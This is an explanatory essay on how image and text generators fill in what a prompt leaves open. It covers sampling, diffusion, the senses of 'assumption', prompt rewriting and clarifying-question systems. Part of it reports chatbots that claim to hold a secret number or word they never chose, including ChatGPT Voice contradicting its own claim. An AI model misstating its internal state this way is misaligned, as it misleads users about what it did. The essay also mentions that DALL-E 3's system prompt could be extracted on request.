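# Can AI systems explain their assumptions? Stated assumptions and the process that produces the output

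## What happens when a prompt leaves something out?

Generative AI systems turn a written request, the prompt, into a picture, a piece of prose or a working program. The prompt almost never specifies everything the output has to contain, so the system fills in the rest. Someone who asks an image generator for "a doctor" gets a picture of one particular person, with an apparent sex, age and skin colour, in some clothes and in some room, none of which the prompt mentioned. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create four billion images a week with the company's products, so systems fill such gaps on a very large scale.

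Could such a system tell the user what it assumed? If so, would its statement describe how the picture was produced, or only what is in it? The answers depend on how the missing details get into the output.

### What a description leaves open

A prompt is underspecified when it leaves open something that the output must settle. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) classifies the ways this happens with pictures. Its first example, "A robot and its pet in a tree", doesn't specify the kind of pet, the viewpoint or the visual style. Some omissions are details nobody bothers to mention, such as where the light comes from or that the people are wearing clothes. Others come from vague words such as "tall", which gives no exact height and which people in different countries judge against different neighbours. A picture of a man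 counting money in a car needs banknotes of a particular currency and a steering wheel on one side or the other, and a picture of a monkey cutting a cake needs something for the monkey to cut with.

Ambiguity is a related problem that is easier to fix. "The man picked up the bat" has two readings, and one more word would make clear which is meant. Adding words to an underspecified prompt settles one detail but usually introduces several more that are left open. For example, if a prompt describes a doctor "in a green coat", the coat's shade, its length, and whether it has buttons are still unspecified. Hutchinson and colleagues conclude that any description of reasonable length will "by necessity omit a great deal of visual information".

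A rough count supports them. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, put the number of possible twenty-token texts at about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. It takes only 313 yes-or-no choices to identify any one of these texts, while a photograph in a 100-kilobyte file records 800,000 such choices. Each short prompt therefore fits a huge number of pictures, and something other than the prompt has to determine which one is produced.

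Prompts for code have the same gaps as prompts for text. Hydari and Iqbal describe a data-analysis program that writes a database query. One run selects the records marked "active", and another selects those marked "active" or "pending". The two queries look nearly alike but return different records.

### Weights, activations and scores

A language model is a very large calculation that uses two kinds of numbers. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model turns input into output and stay the same from one prompt to the next. The activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes each input, so they change with the prompt.

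The calculation ends with a score for every token in the vocabulary, which measures how well that token would continue the text so far. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the model first computes a list of activations for the last position in the text. A mechanism called attention lets this list carry information from all the earlier words. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of weights of the same length. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get that token's score. Real models may also add a small fixed correction for each token.

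Suppose a toy model is continuing the text "The doctor hung up the coat, and then" and has only two activations at the end of it, 1.0 and 0.5. If the weights for "he" are 1.5 and 1.0, the score for "he" is 1.5 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.0. If the weights for "she" are 0.4 and 0.4, the score for "she" is 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. These numbers are invented, and a real model has far more activations and tens of thousands of candidate tokens, but the arithmetic has the same form.

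Scores are not yet probabilities. They can be negative, and they need not add up to one. The softmax function converts them:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $e$ is the constant 2.718…, and $T$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can change. At temperature 1, the exponential step gives $e^{2.0}$ = 7.39 for "he" and $e^{0.6}$ = 1.82 for "she", so "he" gets 7.39 out of 9.21, or about 80%, and "she" gets about 20%. At temperature 0.5, dividing by $T$ doubles both scores, and therefore the difference between them, before the exponential step.

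| Temperature | "he" (score 2.0) | "she" (score 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 6% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |

The weights, activations and scores are identical in all three rows, so how strongly the output leans towards "he" depends partly on a setting outside the network.

### Drawing one token at a time

Up to this point, the same weights, text and numerical conditions produce the same scores every time. Sampling then draws one output at random according to the probabilities. To do this, a program generates a random number between 0 and 1. In the toy case at temperature 1, a number below 0.80 gives "he" and any other number gives "she". The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the whole calculation again for the next one.

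Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so an early random draw can affect much of the text that follows. Once the text contains "he", words such as "his" and "him" become much more probable, so one draw may determine the doctor's sex for a whole page.

The probability of a longer output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If "he" has probability 0.80, and "left" has probability 0.10 after "he", then "he left" has probability 0.08. The output distribution is the set of probabilities for every possible output to one prompt. There are far too many possible outputs to list, but a developer with access to the model can read the probabilities for the next token, and anyone can estimate the larger pattern of outputs by running the same prompt many times.

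Several common settings change the distribution before the draw or remove the draw. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the toy model would write "he" on every run, and an 80% tendency would look to the user like a fixed rule. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.75, "he" reaches the threshold alone, so "she" can never appear, even though the network assigned it a 20% probability.

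A deterministic program generates the random numbers from a starting value called the random seed, and the same seed yields the same series. Hydari and Iqbal show step by step that two copies of a model with the same weights, input, settings and seed must produce the same text. Commercial services often don't reproduce the same text, even with greedy decoding, because their servers process many users' requests together. The size of the batch can change how the hardware rounds its sums, and a tiny difference can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens.

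A standard model applies the same layers in the same order each time and does not branch inside, so Hydari and Iqbal also warn against picturing the network as exploring different lines of reasoning at random and settling on one. The reasoning that some models write out before they answer is itself a series of sampled tokens. In the toy example, the run that gives "she" and the run that gives "he" have the same weights, activations and scores for both words until the draw, and differ only in the random number drawn.

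### From noise to a picture

Many image generators work on another principle, diffusion. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe it as a pair of opposite processes, one that gradually turns data into noise and one that the model learns, which turns noise back into data. For training, a program takes a real picture and mixes random noise into it:

$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon$$

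Here $z_0$ is the clean picture (in most current systems, a compressed version of it), $\varepsilon$ is the noise, and the two factors set their proportions, with more noise at higher values of $t$. The network receives the noisy mixture, the value of $t$ and a numerical encoding of the caption. Training adjusts the network's weights until it predicts the noise well. Subtracting the predicted noise from the mixture leaves an estimate of the clean picture.

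To make a new picture, the system starts from a grid of random noise with no picture underneath. At each step, the network estimates the noise, the system removes a portion of it, and the next step starts from the result. The model that Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) studied in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* takes 28 such steps. Rough structure comes before detail. Yamamoto and colleagues could tell much about the final picture's layout, lighting and viewpoint from the activations at step 6, while textures, clothing, hair and colours became much easier to read in later steps. This suggests that the process fills different gaps in a prompt at different steps. One of their prompts, "capital letter a", gave no colour, and the letter came out dark green.

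The prompt acts on every step. In a widely used technique called classifier-free guidance, the network makes its estimate once with the prompt and once without it, and the system then moves further in the direction in which the two estimates differ. This pulls the picture towards what the prompt mentions. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a photo of flowers", which doesn't specify the colour, the shape or the background. These come from the initial noise and the patterns that the model learned from its training data, and the paper calls the results "implicit decisions".

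So the same request for a doctor produces different people when it starts from different noise, though they may not differ much. Zaleska and colleagues note that "USA President" consistently produces one man, Donald Trump, whatever the noise. The measured defaults for doctors and other professions lie somewhere between that case and an even spread.

In an image generator, the random seed fixes the starting noise, which can affect how well the picture matches the prompt. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) gives the example of five tulip pictures made from one prompt and five samples of noise. Although the samples come from the same distribution, some suit a prompt even under weak guidance, while others drift away from it under strong guidance. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) tested an older model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, on prompts that asked for four objects of some kind against some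 background. It combined eight seeds, eight kinds of object and eight backgrounds to make 512 pictures. Each seed tended to put the objects in its own areas of the frame, whatever the objects were. In a comparison of 16 pictures per seed, one seed gave the right number of objects in 14 pictures and another in 3. The comparison is small, but the gap is wide. Since the prompt specified the number of objects, noise can evidently override what the user wrote as well as fill in what the user left out.

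A language model computes an explicit probability for "she", but a diffusion model has no equivalent number to look up for "woman". The usual way to learn how often it draws a woman is to generate many pictures and count.

### Products built from several models

An "AI" is often several models run in sequence. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers, a language model first revises the user's prompt, and a separate image model then draws the picture. The guide's example is a request for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf". The original prompt leaves unclear which animal wears the scarf. The revised prompt puts it on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and that the style is warm. The language model settles these details in readable text before the drawing starts, but leaves the otter's pose and the background to the image model. A newer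 edition of the guide pairs the language model GPT-6 Astra with the image model GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst.

The rewriting also involves sampling. Microsoft warned in its documentation for the older image model DALL-E 3 that one original prompt might lead to many image variants for this reason. Two runs can therefore diverge at the rewriting stage, the drawing stage, or both.

Other models work alongside these two. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that checks the request before it reaches the image model, and a monitor that examines the inputs and the finished picture and can block either. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a new "thinking mode" that searches the web and reasons in text before producing an image from a basic prompt. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026), OpenAI would not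 tell reporters whether the Images 2.0 image model uses diffusion, token-by-token generation or a mixture, so outsiders cannot be sure which mechanism fills the gaps in that model.

An explanation would most naturally come from the language model that talks with the user, but a different network drew the picture. In the developer guide's example, the image tool returns the picture and the revised prompt, but not the image model's activations.

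### The proposal and the objection

The proposal is for generators to state what they filled in. Beside the picture of the doctor, the system would briefly list its assumptions: a woman, about forty years old, in a modern hospital. The user could then notice what the request had left open and change those details.

The objection is that the system assumed nothing. It applied its weights to an input, random numbers determined the rest, and it never held a premise or had a reason for one. On this view, some model writes any list of assumptions after the fact, and the list may fit the picture perfectly without explaining how the picture was made. Can a stated assumption ever describe the process behind an output, and if not, is it still worth having?

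## What would it mean for a generator to have assumed something?

Suppose that over many runs of the prompt "a doctor at work", 30% of an image generator's pictures show women and 70% show men. On one run it returns a picture of a woman, and next to the picture is the sentence "I assumed the doctor was a woman." That sentence could mean four different things, and whether it is true depends on which one is meant.

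| Sense of "assumed" | The claim | What could show it false | Result here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The picture settles a point that the prompt left open | Reading the prompt and looking at the picture | True |
| Default | The generator usually shows a woman for this prompt | Running the prompt many times | False |
| Cause | An internal state that represents "woman" helped to produce this picture | Changing that state and finishing the run again | Undecided |
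| Belief | The system believed the doctor was a woman, or had a reason to show one | No test, until a theory specifies what beliefs and reasons are | Undecided |

### Content: what the output settles

Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, gives an exact definition of the content sense for computer code. A statement is an implicit assumption of a prompt and the resulting program if it meets three conditions:

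1. The prompt doesn't state it.
2. The program behaves as if it were true.
3. At least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but give a meaningfully different program.

"Meaningfully different" has a precise test: the two programs must behave differently on at least one input that the prompt allows.

One of Wu's examples is a request to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The language model GPT-4o answered with seven lines of code that return the positions of the two numbers, though the prompt would equally allow the numbers themselves. The code returns an empty list when no pair exists, where another program might report an error. Wu also counts the use of a hash map, a kind of lookup table, as an assumption. That choice can change the answer as well as the speed and memory use. If the list is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the target is 5, a program that compares each number with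 all the later ones finds 1 and 4 first, while a program that reads through the list once and uses a hash map to look up each missing partner among the numbers already read finds 2 and 3 first.

The doctor example meets all three conditions. The prompt doesn't mention sex, the picture shows a woman, and a picture of a man would also have fitted. The claim would be false if the prompt had contained the word "she", or if the picture showed the doctor from behind in a surgical gown, with no visible sign of their sex. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest deliberately using stick figures or people facing away to avoid specifying details that the prompt left open.

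Anyone with the prompt and the output can check Wu's conditions without knowing how the output was produced. The same program would meet them if a person had written it or if it had come from random typing. Wu nevertheless describes the resulting list as a diagnosis of "which decisions the LLM already made", which is a claim about how the program was produced and so goes further than the definition.

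*HiddenLens* (2026) offers a rival definition for software requirements, in which a hidden assumption is a statement that is necessary for a correct program but missing from the requirement. The philosopher Helgesson, who finds that his field has done little to clarify the phrase "implicit assumption", also mentions both assumptions people make and assumptions an argument needs. The two kinds can be opposites, as in another of Wu's examples, a login program that protects stored passwords with MD5, an outdated and weak method. Wu's definition lists MD5 because the program uses it. The *HiddenLens* definition would instead list strong password protection, which a correct login program needs and this one lacks. For the doctor, the *HiddenLens* definition gives no entry about sex, since a man or a woman would be equally correct. Wu's definition therefore fits annotation better, because annotation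 describes what an output contains.

### Default: what the generator usually does

*KG-FairDiff* (2026) gives a formula for how often an attribute appears:

$$\pi_p(a) = P_{x \sim G(\cdot \mid p)}\,[\,h(x) = a\,]$$

Here $G$ is the generator, $p$ is the prompt, $x$ is a picture drawn at random from the output distribution, and $h$ is a classifier, a program that sorts each picture into a category. The formula gives the probability that a picture falls into category $a$. The default is the category with the highest probability. In the example, the probability is 0.3 for a woman and 0.7 for a man, so the default is a man. "It assumed the doctor was a woman" is therefore false in this sense, even though the picture shows a woman.

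Finding this out takes more than a handful of runs. With three runs, there is a 22% chance that most of the pictures show women. With 100 runs, the chance is below one in 10,000. The answer also depends on the classifier and the generator's settings. A classifier that sorts every face into "man" or "woman" has no category for pictures in which the sex is unclear. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) cites evidence that stronger guidance towards the prompt makes existing imbalances larger.

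An output can also contain an assumption that never varies. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) took up to 25 samples from code-writing models on underspecified tasks. On a large fraction of the tasks, the models kept to a single interpretation, so the samples gave no sign that the description had left anything open. Wu's third condition still holds in such cases because it requires only that an alternative satisfy the prompt, even if the model never produces it. A user who reruns the prompt to see what varies will miss these assumptions.

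### Cause: what happened inside this run

A run that shows a woman and a run that shows a man differ only in their random starting noise. The causal claim is that, at some step between the noise and the finished image, the network computed activations that represented the doctor as a woman, and that those activations helped make the later steps draw one. The difference in noise doesn't imply that the noise itself represents a woman, just as a shuffled deck doesn't represent the winner of the card game.

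Some experiments change the prompt and hold the noise fixed. *Strike a POSE* (2026) generates pairs of pictures from the same noise, with prompts for "a man" or "a woman" working in some occupation, so any difference within a pair must come from that word. This isolates the effect of specifying a gender, but the doctor prompt doesn't specify one, and the comparison doesn't examine what happens inside the network.

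Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FairFlow*, intervened inside the network. They started with two prompts that named the same occupation but differed in sex or race, and ran both from the same seed. During the early part of one run, they replaced the output of a single layer with that layer's output from the other run, and then let the altered run finish. They scored each layer $l$ by how close the altered picture came to the other run's picture:

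$$C(l) = 1 - \mathrm{LPIPS}\left(x_l^{\text{altered}},\; x^{\text{other}}\right)$$

LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, so a high score means that replacing the layer's output brought the picture close to the other one. In the image model FLUX.1-dev, the scores peaked sharply at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54. This is good evidence that activations at a few layers influence the picture much more than the rest. It is weaker evidence about sex, because LPIPS compares whole pictures, so a layer that affects pose or lighting could also score well.

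A direct way to test whether the generator assumed the doctor was a woman is to keep the prompt and the noise the same, find the activations that seem to encode "woman", shift them to values typical of "man", and finish the run. If the picture still showed a woman, that would count against the claim that those activations carried the assumption, though the network might hold the same information elsewhere. If it showed a man, the rest of the picture should stay much the same, and researchers should also try an equally large shift in a random direction as a control.

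That last condition is hard to meet. d'Audiffret and colleagues show six generated faces, all women, and the six faces that result when their method steers the group towards a balance of the sexes. Three became men, but all six also turned to face the camera. Showing that steering can produce a man also leaves open whether the original run relied on the same state to produce a woman. Neither the picture nor the 30% figure can settle the causal claim about the invented doctor.

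When only a random draw determines whether a language model writes "he" or "she", no internal state can explain why it wrote "she". The claim that an assumption caused the output can therefore be false of the first pronoun and still be true of the rest of the page, because the model computes the rest with "she" in its input.

### A formula that looks like a choice

There is a tempting shortcut to the causal claim. Sakurai and Sato (2025), in *FairT2I*, write the probability of a picture as a sum over the values of an attribute such as sex:

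$$p(\text{image} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_a p(a \mid \text{prompt})\; p(\text{image} \mid a, \text{prompt})$$

The formula holds for every generator, whatever happens inside it. Its right-hand side looks like a procedure that first picks a sex with probability $p(a \mid \text{prompt})$ and then draws a picture of a person of that sex, but a generator need not work that way.

To see why, consider a toy generator that can produce only a small number of pictures. Its pictures of women have a total probability of 0.3, and its pictures of men have the other 0.7. One picture of a woman has probability 0.003, so its probability is 0.003 / 0.3 = 0.01 among the pictures of women and zero among the pictures of men. Weighting these by the probability of each group gives 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.003, the original probability. After sorting the pictures into groups, the calculation only divides by the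 total probability of the women's group and then multiplies by it again.

The formula works equally well for any way of sorting the pictures. If we sorted them by whether they contain an odd or an even number of dark pixels, it would seem to describe a generator that begins by choosing "even". We could also put sex first and coat colour second, or the other way round. Both versions are correct, but they cannot both give the order of events.

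Diffusion makes it easier to see how a generator could do without a choice. Sakurai and Sato derive a rule for the direction in which a picture $x$ becomes more probable given the prompt $y$:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) = \sum_a p(a \mid x, y)\; \nabla_x \log p(x \mid a, y)$$

The symbol $\nabla_x$ stands for the change in the picture that raises the probability fastest. The overall direction is an average of the directions for women and for men, weighted by the probability of each given the picture so far. When the rule is applied to the noisy picture at each step, the weights start at about 0.3 for women and 0.7 for men, because pure noise contains almost no information about the final person. As the picture clears, one weight rises to 1 and the other falls to 0. An ideal generator that followed this rule would show women in 30% of runs without picking a sex at any single moment. The shift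 can still be quick, and d'Audiffret and colleagues place it in the early phases of the process.

A developer can also build a system that does choose first, as Sakurai and Sato did with FairT2I. A language model lists attributes that the prompt leaves open, a program samples a value for each, and the system adds the result to the prompt, for instance "gender: non-binary", before the image model starts. They were responding to cases like "A portrait photo of a firefighter", for which Stable Diffusion 3.5-large produced nine pictures, all of white men. In their system, "it assumed the firefighter was a woman" can describe an event that happened before image generation began and affected the image. People can say the same thing about an ordinary generator in which no such event occurred.

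### Games with a secret that nobody chose

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) consider a game of 20 Questions in which the user asks a chatbot to think of an object. After some questions the user gives up, and the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. That couldn't happen if it had settled on one object at the start.

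Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove a general version. Suppose each reply depends only on the visible conversation and fresh randomness, and two secret words still fit the conversation. For some next question, the two words require different answers. The conversation is the same whichever word is the secret, so the probabilities of the replies are also the same, and they cannot be right for both words. To test whether a system has actually chosen a word, Baldelli and colleagues copy a conversation partway through. In one copy they ask for the secret, and in each of the others they ask whether the secret is a particular word that still fits. A system with a stored secret should confirm one word and reject the rest. Standard chat models of all sizes failed this test.

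A system can host a guessing game correctly without keeping a secret number. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) studied Bulls-and-Cows, in which a player guesses a five-digit number and the host reports how many digits are right. They simulated a host that doesn't fix a number at the start. For each guess, it finds all the numbers that fit its earlier answers, picks one at random, gives the score for that number and then discards it. The results follow exactly the same distribution as those of a host that fixes a number at the start. In simulations of 300 games each, players needed an average of 5.92 guesses against either host.

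Real systems play worse, and their mistakes reveal that they haven't picked a number. Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT Voice. In all five, it claimed to have picked a number but contradicted itself. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the players guessed that number, ChatGPT replied that only two digits were right. Five games is a small sample, but the errors are clear. A more capable system might make no errors and still not have picked a number, so consistent answers are not evidence that it picked one.

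These results don't carry over directly to a picture of a doctor. A chat system that passes only the visible text from turn to turn can't store hidden information between turns, though some newer systems keep hidden reasoning. A diffusion model passes the half-finished picture from each step to the next, and that picture can carry information about the doctor's sex before a person could see it. An intervention is needed to find out whether it does and whether later steps use that information.

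### Belief: what the system took to be true

Even a successful intervention would not settle whether the generator had a belief. It would show that a state representing "woman" helped to cause the picture, but people disagree about what more a belief requires. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a dialogue system can play a character who has beliefs, but that it makes little sense to say the system itself literally has them. Someone who counts any internal state with the right effects as a belief would reach a different conclusion from the same experiment.

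It also matters which belief the sentence ascribes. It could be "this doctor is a woman", which concerns one imagined person, or "doctors are usually women", a generalisation that would be odd to ascribe to a generator that shows men in 70% of its runs. A human illustrator who draws a woman may hold neither belief and may have had a particular friend in mind.

### Why a list of assumptions is never complete

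Even in the content sense, where checking is easiest, no list of assumptions could be complete. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that what people leave unsaid because it seems normal is potentially unbounded. The philosopher John Searle similarly argued in 1978 that the background assumptions behind a sentence's literal meaning "are not all and could not all be realized" in its structure (quoted in *A contextualist challenge*). For example, someone who orders a steak takes for granted that it won't arrive encased in concrete, and no reasonable person would specify this when ordering.

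A longer list doesn't solve the problem, because each entry leaves details open, just as extra words in a prompt do. A list that settled every visible detail would have to contain as much information as the picture. A developer also can't draw up a fixed set of attributes for all prompts. Sakurai and Sato reject that approach because prompts vary too much, and instead have a language model propose attributes for each prompt.

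So whoever designs the annotation has to choose which assumptions to include. Wu's list for the login program has five entries, covering matters such as password storage and what happens after failed attempts. It leaves out whether "Anna" and "anna" are the same username, though a working login program has to treat them one way or the other. *HiddenLens* would limit the list to what a correct program needs, but notes that this varies with the field, the setting and the people involved.

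A selective list of assumptions can mislead even when every entry is true. If the note beside the doctor's picture mentions her sex and age but not her skin colour, a reader may conclude that the prompt specified her skin colour, or that the picture required no assumption about it.

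## How would an image generator state its assumptions?

A model could list its assumptions in a caption after it makes the picture, or before it starts drawing, when the user can still change the list. Only the earlier list can affect the picture.

### Why anyone would want a list

The case for a list of assumptions rests on what users fail to notice, whether or not the generator has beliefs. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *RECOMPOSER*, watched eight professionals make pictures for their own work, partly with an ordinary chat-based generator. A marketing manager wanted a clay style to match the company's existing graphics but forgot to put that in the prompt. The picture came back in an animated style, and the manager kept refining it without asking for clay until the researchers pointed this out. An account manager making a picture for staff training hadn't described the people in it,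 so the model supplied their faces, apparent demographics and uniforms. The account manager then stopped making large changes, explaining, "I'm just reacting to what it's already created."

The first version a person sees biases their later judgements towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. A line such as "Style: animated (your prompt gave none)" takes a second to read and might have reminded the user of the clay.

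These two cases come from a small study, but the complaint is common. For *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024), Hahn, Zeng and colleagues surveyed 143 people who use image generators at least once a month. Of these, 60% reported frustration with incorrect assumptions, and 83% with how many times they had to revise a prompt.

### A caption written after the picture

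The simplest design adds a second model that can read images. It receives the prompt and the finished picture, and lists the details in the picture that the prompt left open. The parts for this have existed for years. *Is the Elephant Flying?* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) tested whether generators drew what users meant by ambiguous prompts such as "An elephant and a bird flying". The researchers gave each picture to a model that answers questions about images, along with a question such as "Is the elephant flying?" With questions like "Is the doctor a woman?" and "Is the doctor indoors?", the same method would produce an annotation.

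This kind of caption works with any generator, including one whose developer reveals nothing about it. It can also cover details that came from the starting noise and don't appear in any text. It can fail in ordinary ways, because the second model may misread the picture or nobody may think to ask about the wedding ring.

But unless the captioning model has access to the image model's internal states, its list describes only the content of the picture, and would be just as true if the picture were a photograph. "The picture shows a woman; your prompt didn't specify" is an accurate caption, while "I assumed the doctor was a woman" suggests knowledge that the captioning model doesn't have. The caption also arrives after the user has seen the picture and begun to anchor on it.

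### Rewriting the prompt

In many image generators, a language model expands the user's prompt before the image is made, and the expanded prompt is something like a list of assumptions. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) says that the company tuned ChatGPT to make vague requests more detailed, "filling in interesting details to generate a more compelling image".

*Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024), an article from the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, records some of these expansions. The prompt "Generate a banana" became a paragraph about a ripe, whole, unpeeled banana on a white background. Anyone who wanted a green banana or a bunch could read it and see what to change.

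Their test with pictures of people went less well. They entered "a successful person" 20 times. A typical rewritten prompt described someone in a tailored suit, with a luxury watch and a briefcase, in a modern office overlooking a city. None of the 20 rewritten prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, yet all 20 pictures showed someone who appeared to be white, male and young.

| Detail | In the user's prompt? | In the rewritten prompt? | In the pictures? |
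|---|---|---|---|
| City office | No | Yes, typically | Yes |
| Business clothes | No | Yes, typically | Yes |
| White, male and young | No | No, in all 20 | Yes, in all 20 |

The image model must have supplied the details in the last row, since the text it received didn't mention them. Displaying the rewritten prompt would have told users about the briefcase but not the sex or ethnicity of the person holding it. A caption written afterwards would have included all three, making it the better record of the output, though the rewritten prompt is a better record of what the image model was given.

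OpenAI knew that its model had such defaults. In an early trial, its pictures of people tended to show people who were white, young and female. Baum and Villasenor's pictures of successful people all showed men, so the default evidently depends on the prompt. OpenAI responded by having ChatGPT add more varied descriptions of people to prompts that didn't describe them. Baum and Villasenor seem to have found that asking for a "group" is one of the triggers. ChatGPT rewrote "A group of rich people" as "A diverse group of elegantly dressed people", but its rewrite of "rich people" didn't mention diversity. Even so, slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures for the "group" prompt showed a range of skin tones. The article quotes only one of the rewrites of that prompt, so it's unclear whether the word "diverse" had no effect on some pictures or was missing from some of the rewrites.

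The system card also warns that rewriting can change what the user meant. Early versions sometimes added people to a scene or gave human characteristics to non-human things. One of its examples shows an influence that can't be found by reading the prompt. The prompt described a woman playing the violin, with no mention of her race, and a man beside her playing the guitar. Describing the man as Asian tended to make the violinist look Asian too, but describing him as African had no such effect. A list of assumptions drawn from the prompt would have a correct entry for the guitarist and no entry for the violinist, even when the description of him had influenced how she looked.

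### What users get to see

Companies have disclosed these additions unevenly. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for an earlier generator that took effect when a prompt such as "firefighter" gave no race or gender. In the company's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The announcement disclosed a general policy, but users couldn't learn from it whether the policy had affected a particular picture.

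For DALL·E 3, the rules were in the system prompt, the instructions that OpenAI places ahead of the user's request. According to The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI*, anyone could get the text by asking for it. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, one developer who had come across the added ethnicities by accident asked the company to disclose the practice so that customers could decide whether they wanted it.

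Developers can now see more than that, because OpenAI's programming interface can return the revised prompt with the picture, and an app built on it could display the text. For ordinary users, the newest version, ChatGPT Images 2.5, adds sketches, templates and shared prompts, which OpenAI presents as ways to control the result. These help people specify more, but they don't list what remains unspecified. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* also mentions an invisible watermark and C2PA metadata, a standard record of a file's origin. Their stated purpose is to identify pictures made with the company's tools, not the details those tools filled in.

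More of the decisions behind an image may soon be written down, though. According to The Next Web, the thinking mode introduced with Images 2.0 plans the composition and the spatial relationships between objects before it draws. If the plan is in words, a product could show it to users.

### The Gemini episode

In February 2024, Google paused a Gemini feature that generated images of people, three weeks after launching it. Users had shown that it depicted German soldiers from the Second World War as racially diverse. A Google executive wrote that some of the images were "inaccurate or even offensive", and co-founder Sergey Brin said, "We definitely messed up on the image generation." Baum and Villasenor, who quote both statements, describe several attempts to make generated people more diverse that backfired, including this one. Meta's image generator drew similar criticism for its pictures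 of the US Founding Fathers.

On this account, the soldiers looked as they did because Google had taken a product-wide measure to vary the people shown, and a note could have reported this. Google could have accurately described the process by writing "This product varies the ethnicity of people in its pictures", without examining a single activation. How exact the note could be depends on how the measure worked, which Baum and Villasenor don't specify. If the product added words to prompts, Google could have quoted the words added in that run. If Google had built the variety in through training, it could have stated the policy, but not shown that the policy was responsible for a particular soldier.

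A caption written from the picture alone would have been much less useful, because it would have left out the setting, which users couldn't see. "The soldiers are of several ethnicities" is correct, but users could see that for themselves.

The note wouldn't have made the pictures accurate, and an annotation system could repeat the mistake behind them. A prompt that doesn't mention ethnicity can still restrict it, because the time and place it specifies narrow the range of plausible people. Baum and Villasenor make the same point about street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo. A useful list has to separate what the prompt doesn't mention from what it leaves open.

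### Questions before drawing

A system can also ask about an ambiguity instead of stating an assumption. Mehrabi and colleagues gave small language models one worked example for each of six kinds of ambiguity, then had them write a clarifying question for each of 1,200 prompts. Some of the prompts describe people whose identity is unclear, which the paper illustrates with "doctor talking to a nurse", where the sex of both is unspecified. The researchers then added the user's answer to the original prompt and gave the combined text to the image model.

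A user can tell from a question that a detail is undecided, but not how the generator would have decided it without an answer. Someone who skips the question about the nurse, for example, still doesn't know how the nurse will look.

Hahn and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, combined questions with a display of expected answers, which they call a belief graph. The name comes from older AI research, in which a "belief state" is a set of probabilities over the ways the world might be. It doesn't imply that the system believes anything in the ordinary sense. Their system works as follows:

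1. A language model reads the prompt and lists the things that may appear. Some are explicit, such as the breakfast and the table in "homemade breakfast on a wooden table". Others are implicit, such as a fork. A third group covers the background, such as the visual style and the time of day.
2. It gives each thing a probability of appearing, and gives each attribute several candidate values with their own probabilities. In the paper's example, a fork has a probability of 35%, and American cuisine 9%.
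3. It gives every item an importance score between 0 and 1.
4. The system shows the graph and asks a question about something uncertain.
5. The user answers, or edits the graph directly. The language model merges the new information into a longer prompt and builds a new graph from it.
6. When the exchange is over, an ordinary image model draws from the final prompt.

In one version of the system, a formula chooses the question. It multiplies an item's importance by its entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

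$$\text{score} = \text{importance} \times H, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

In an invented example, the graph for "a doctor at work" gives a 70% chance that the doctor is a man and a 30% chance that the doctor is a woman, with an importance of 0.8. The entropy is 0.88, so the score is about 0.7. The graph also gives a 50% chance that the doctor has a pen in the pocket, with an importance of 0.1. The pen has the higher entropy, 1.0, but a score of only 0.1, so the system asks about the doctor's sex. The importance score keeps the system from asking about details that are uncertain but trivial, such as the pen.

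The formula depends on the language model's numbers being accurate. In one exchange, the system asked whether there was a cake, even though the prompt mentioned one. This can happen when the language model gives something the prompt explicitly mentions a probability below 100%.

### What the graph represents

To test the system, Hahn and colleagues started from a target picture, gave the system a short description of it, and had a second language model play a user who knew the details. After the system had asked 15 questions, they compared its picture with a full description of the target. Pictures drawn straight from the short description scored between 0.30 and 0.37 on an automatic measure of fit, depending on the collection of pictures. Those drawn after the best questioner's 15 questions scored between 0.66 and 0.96.

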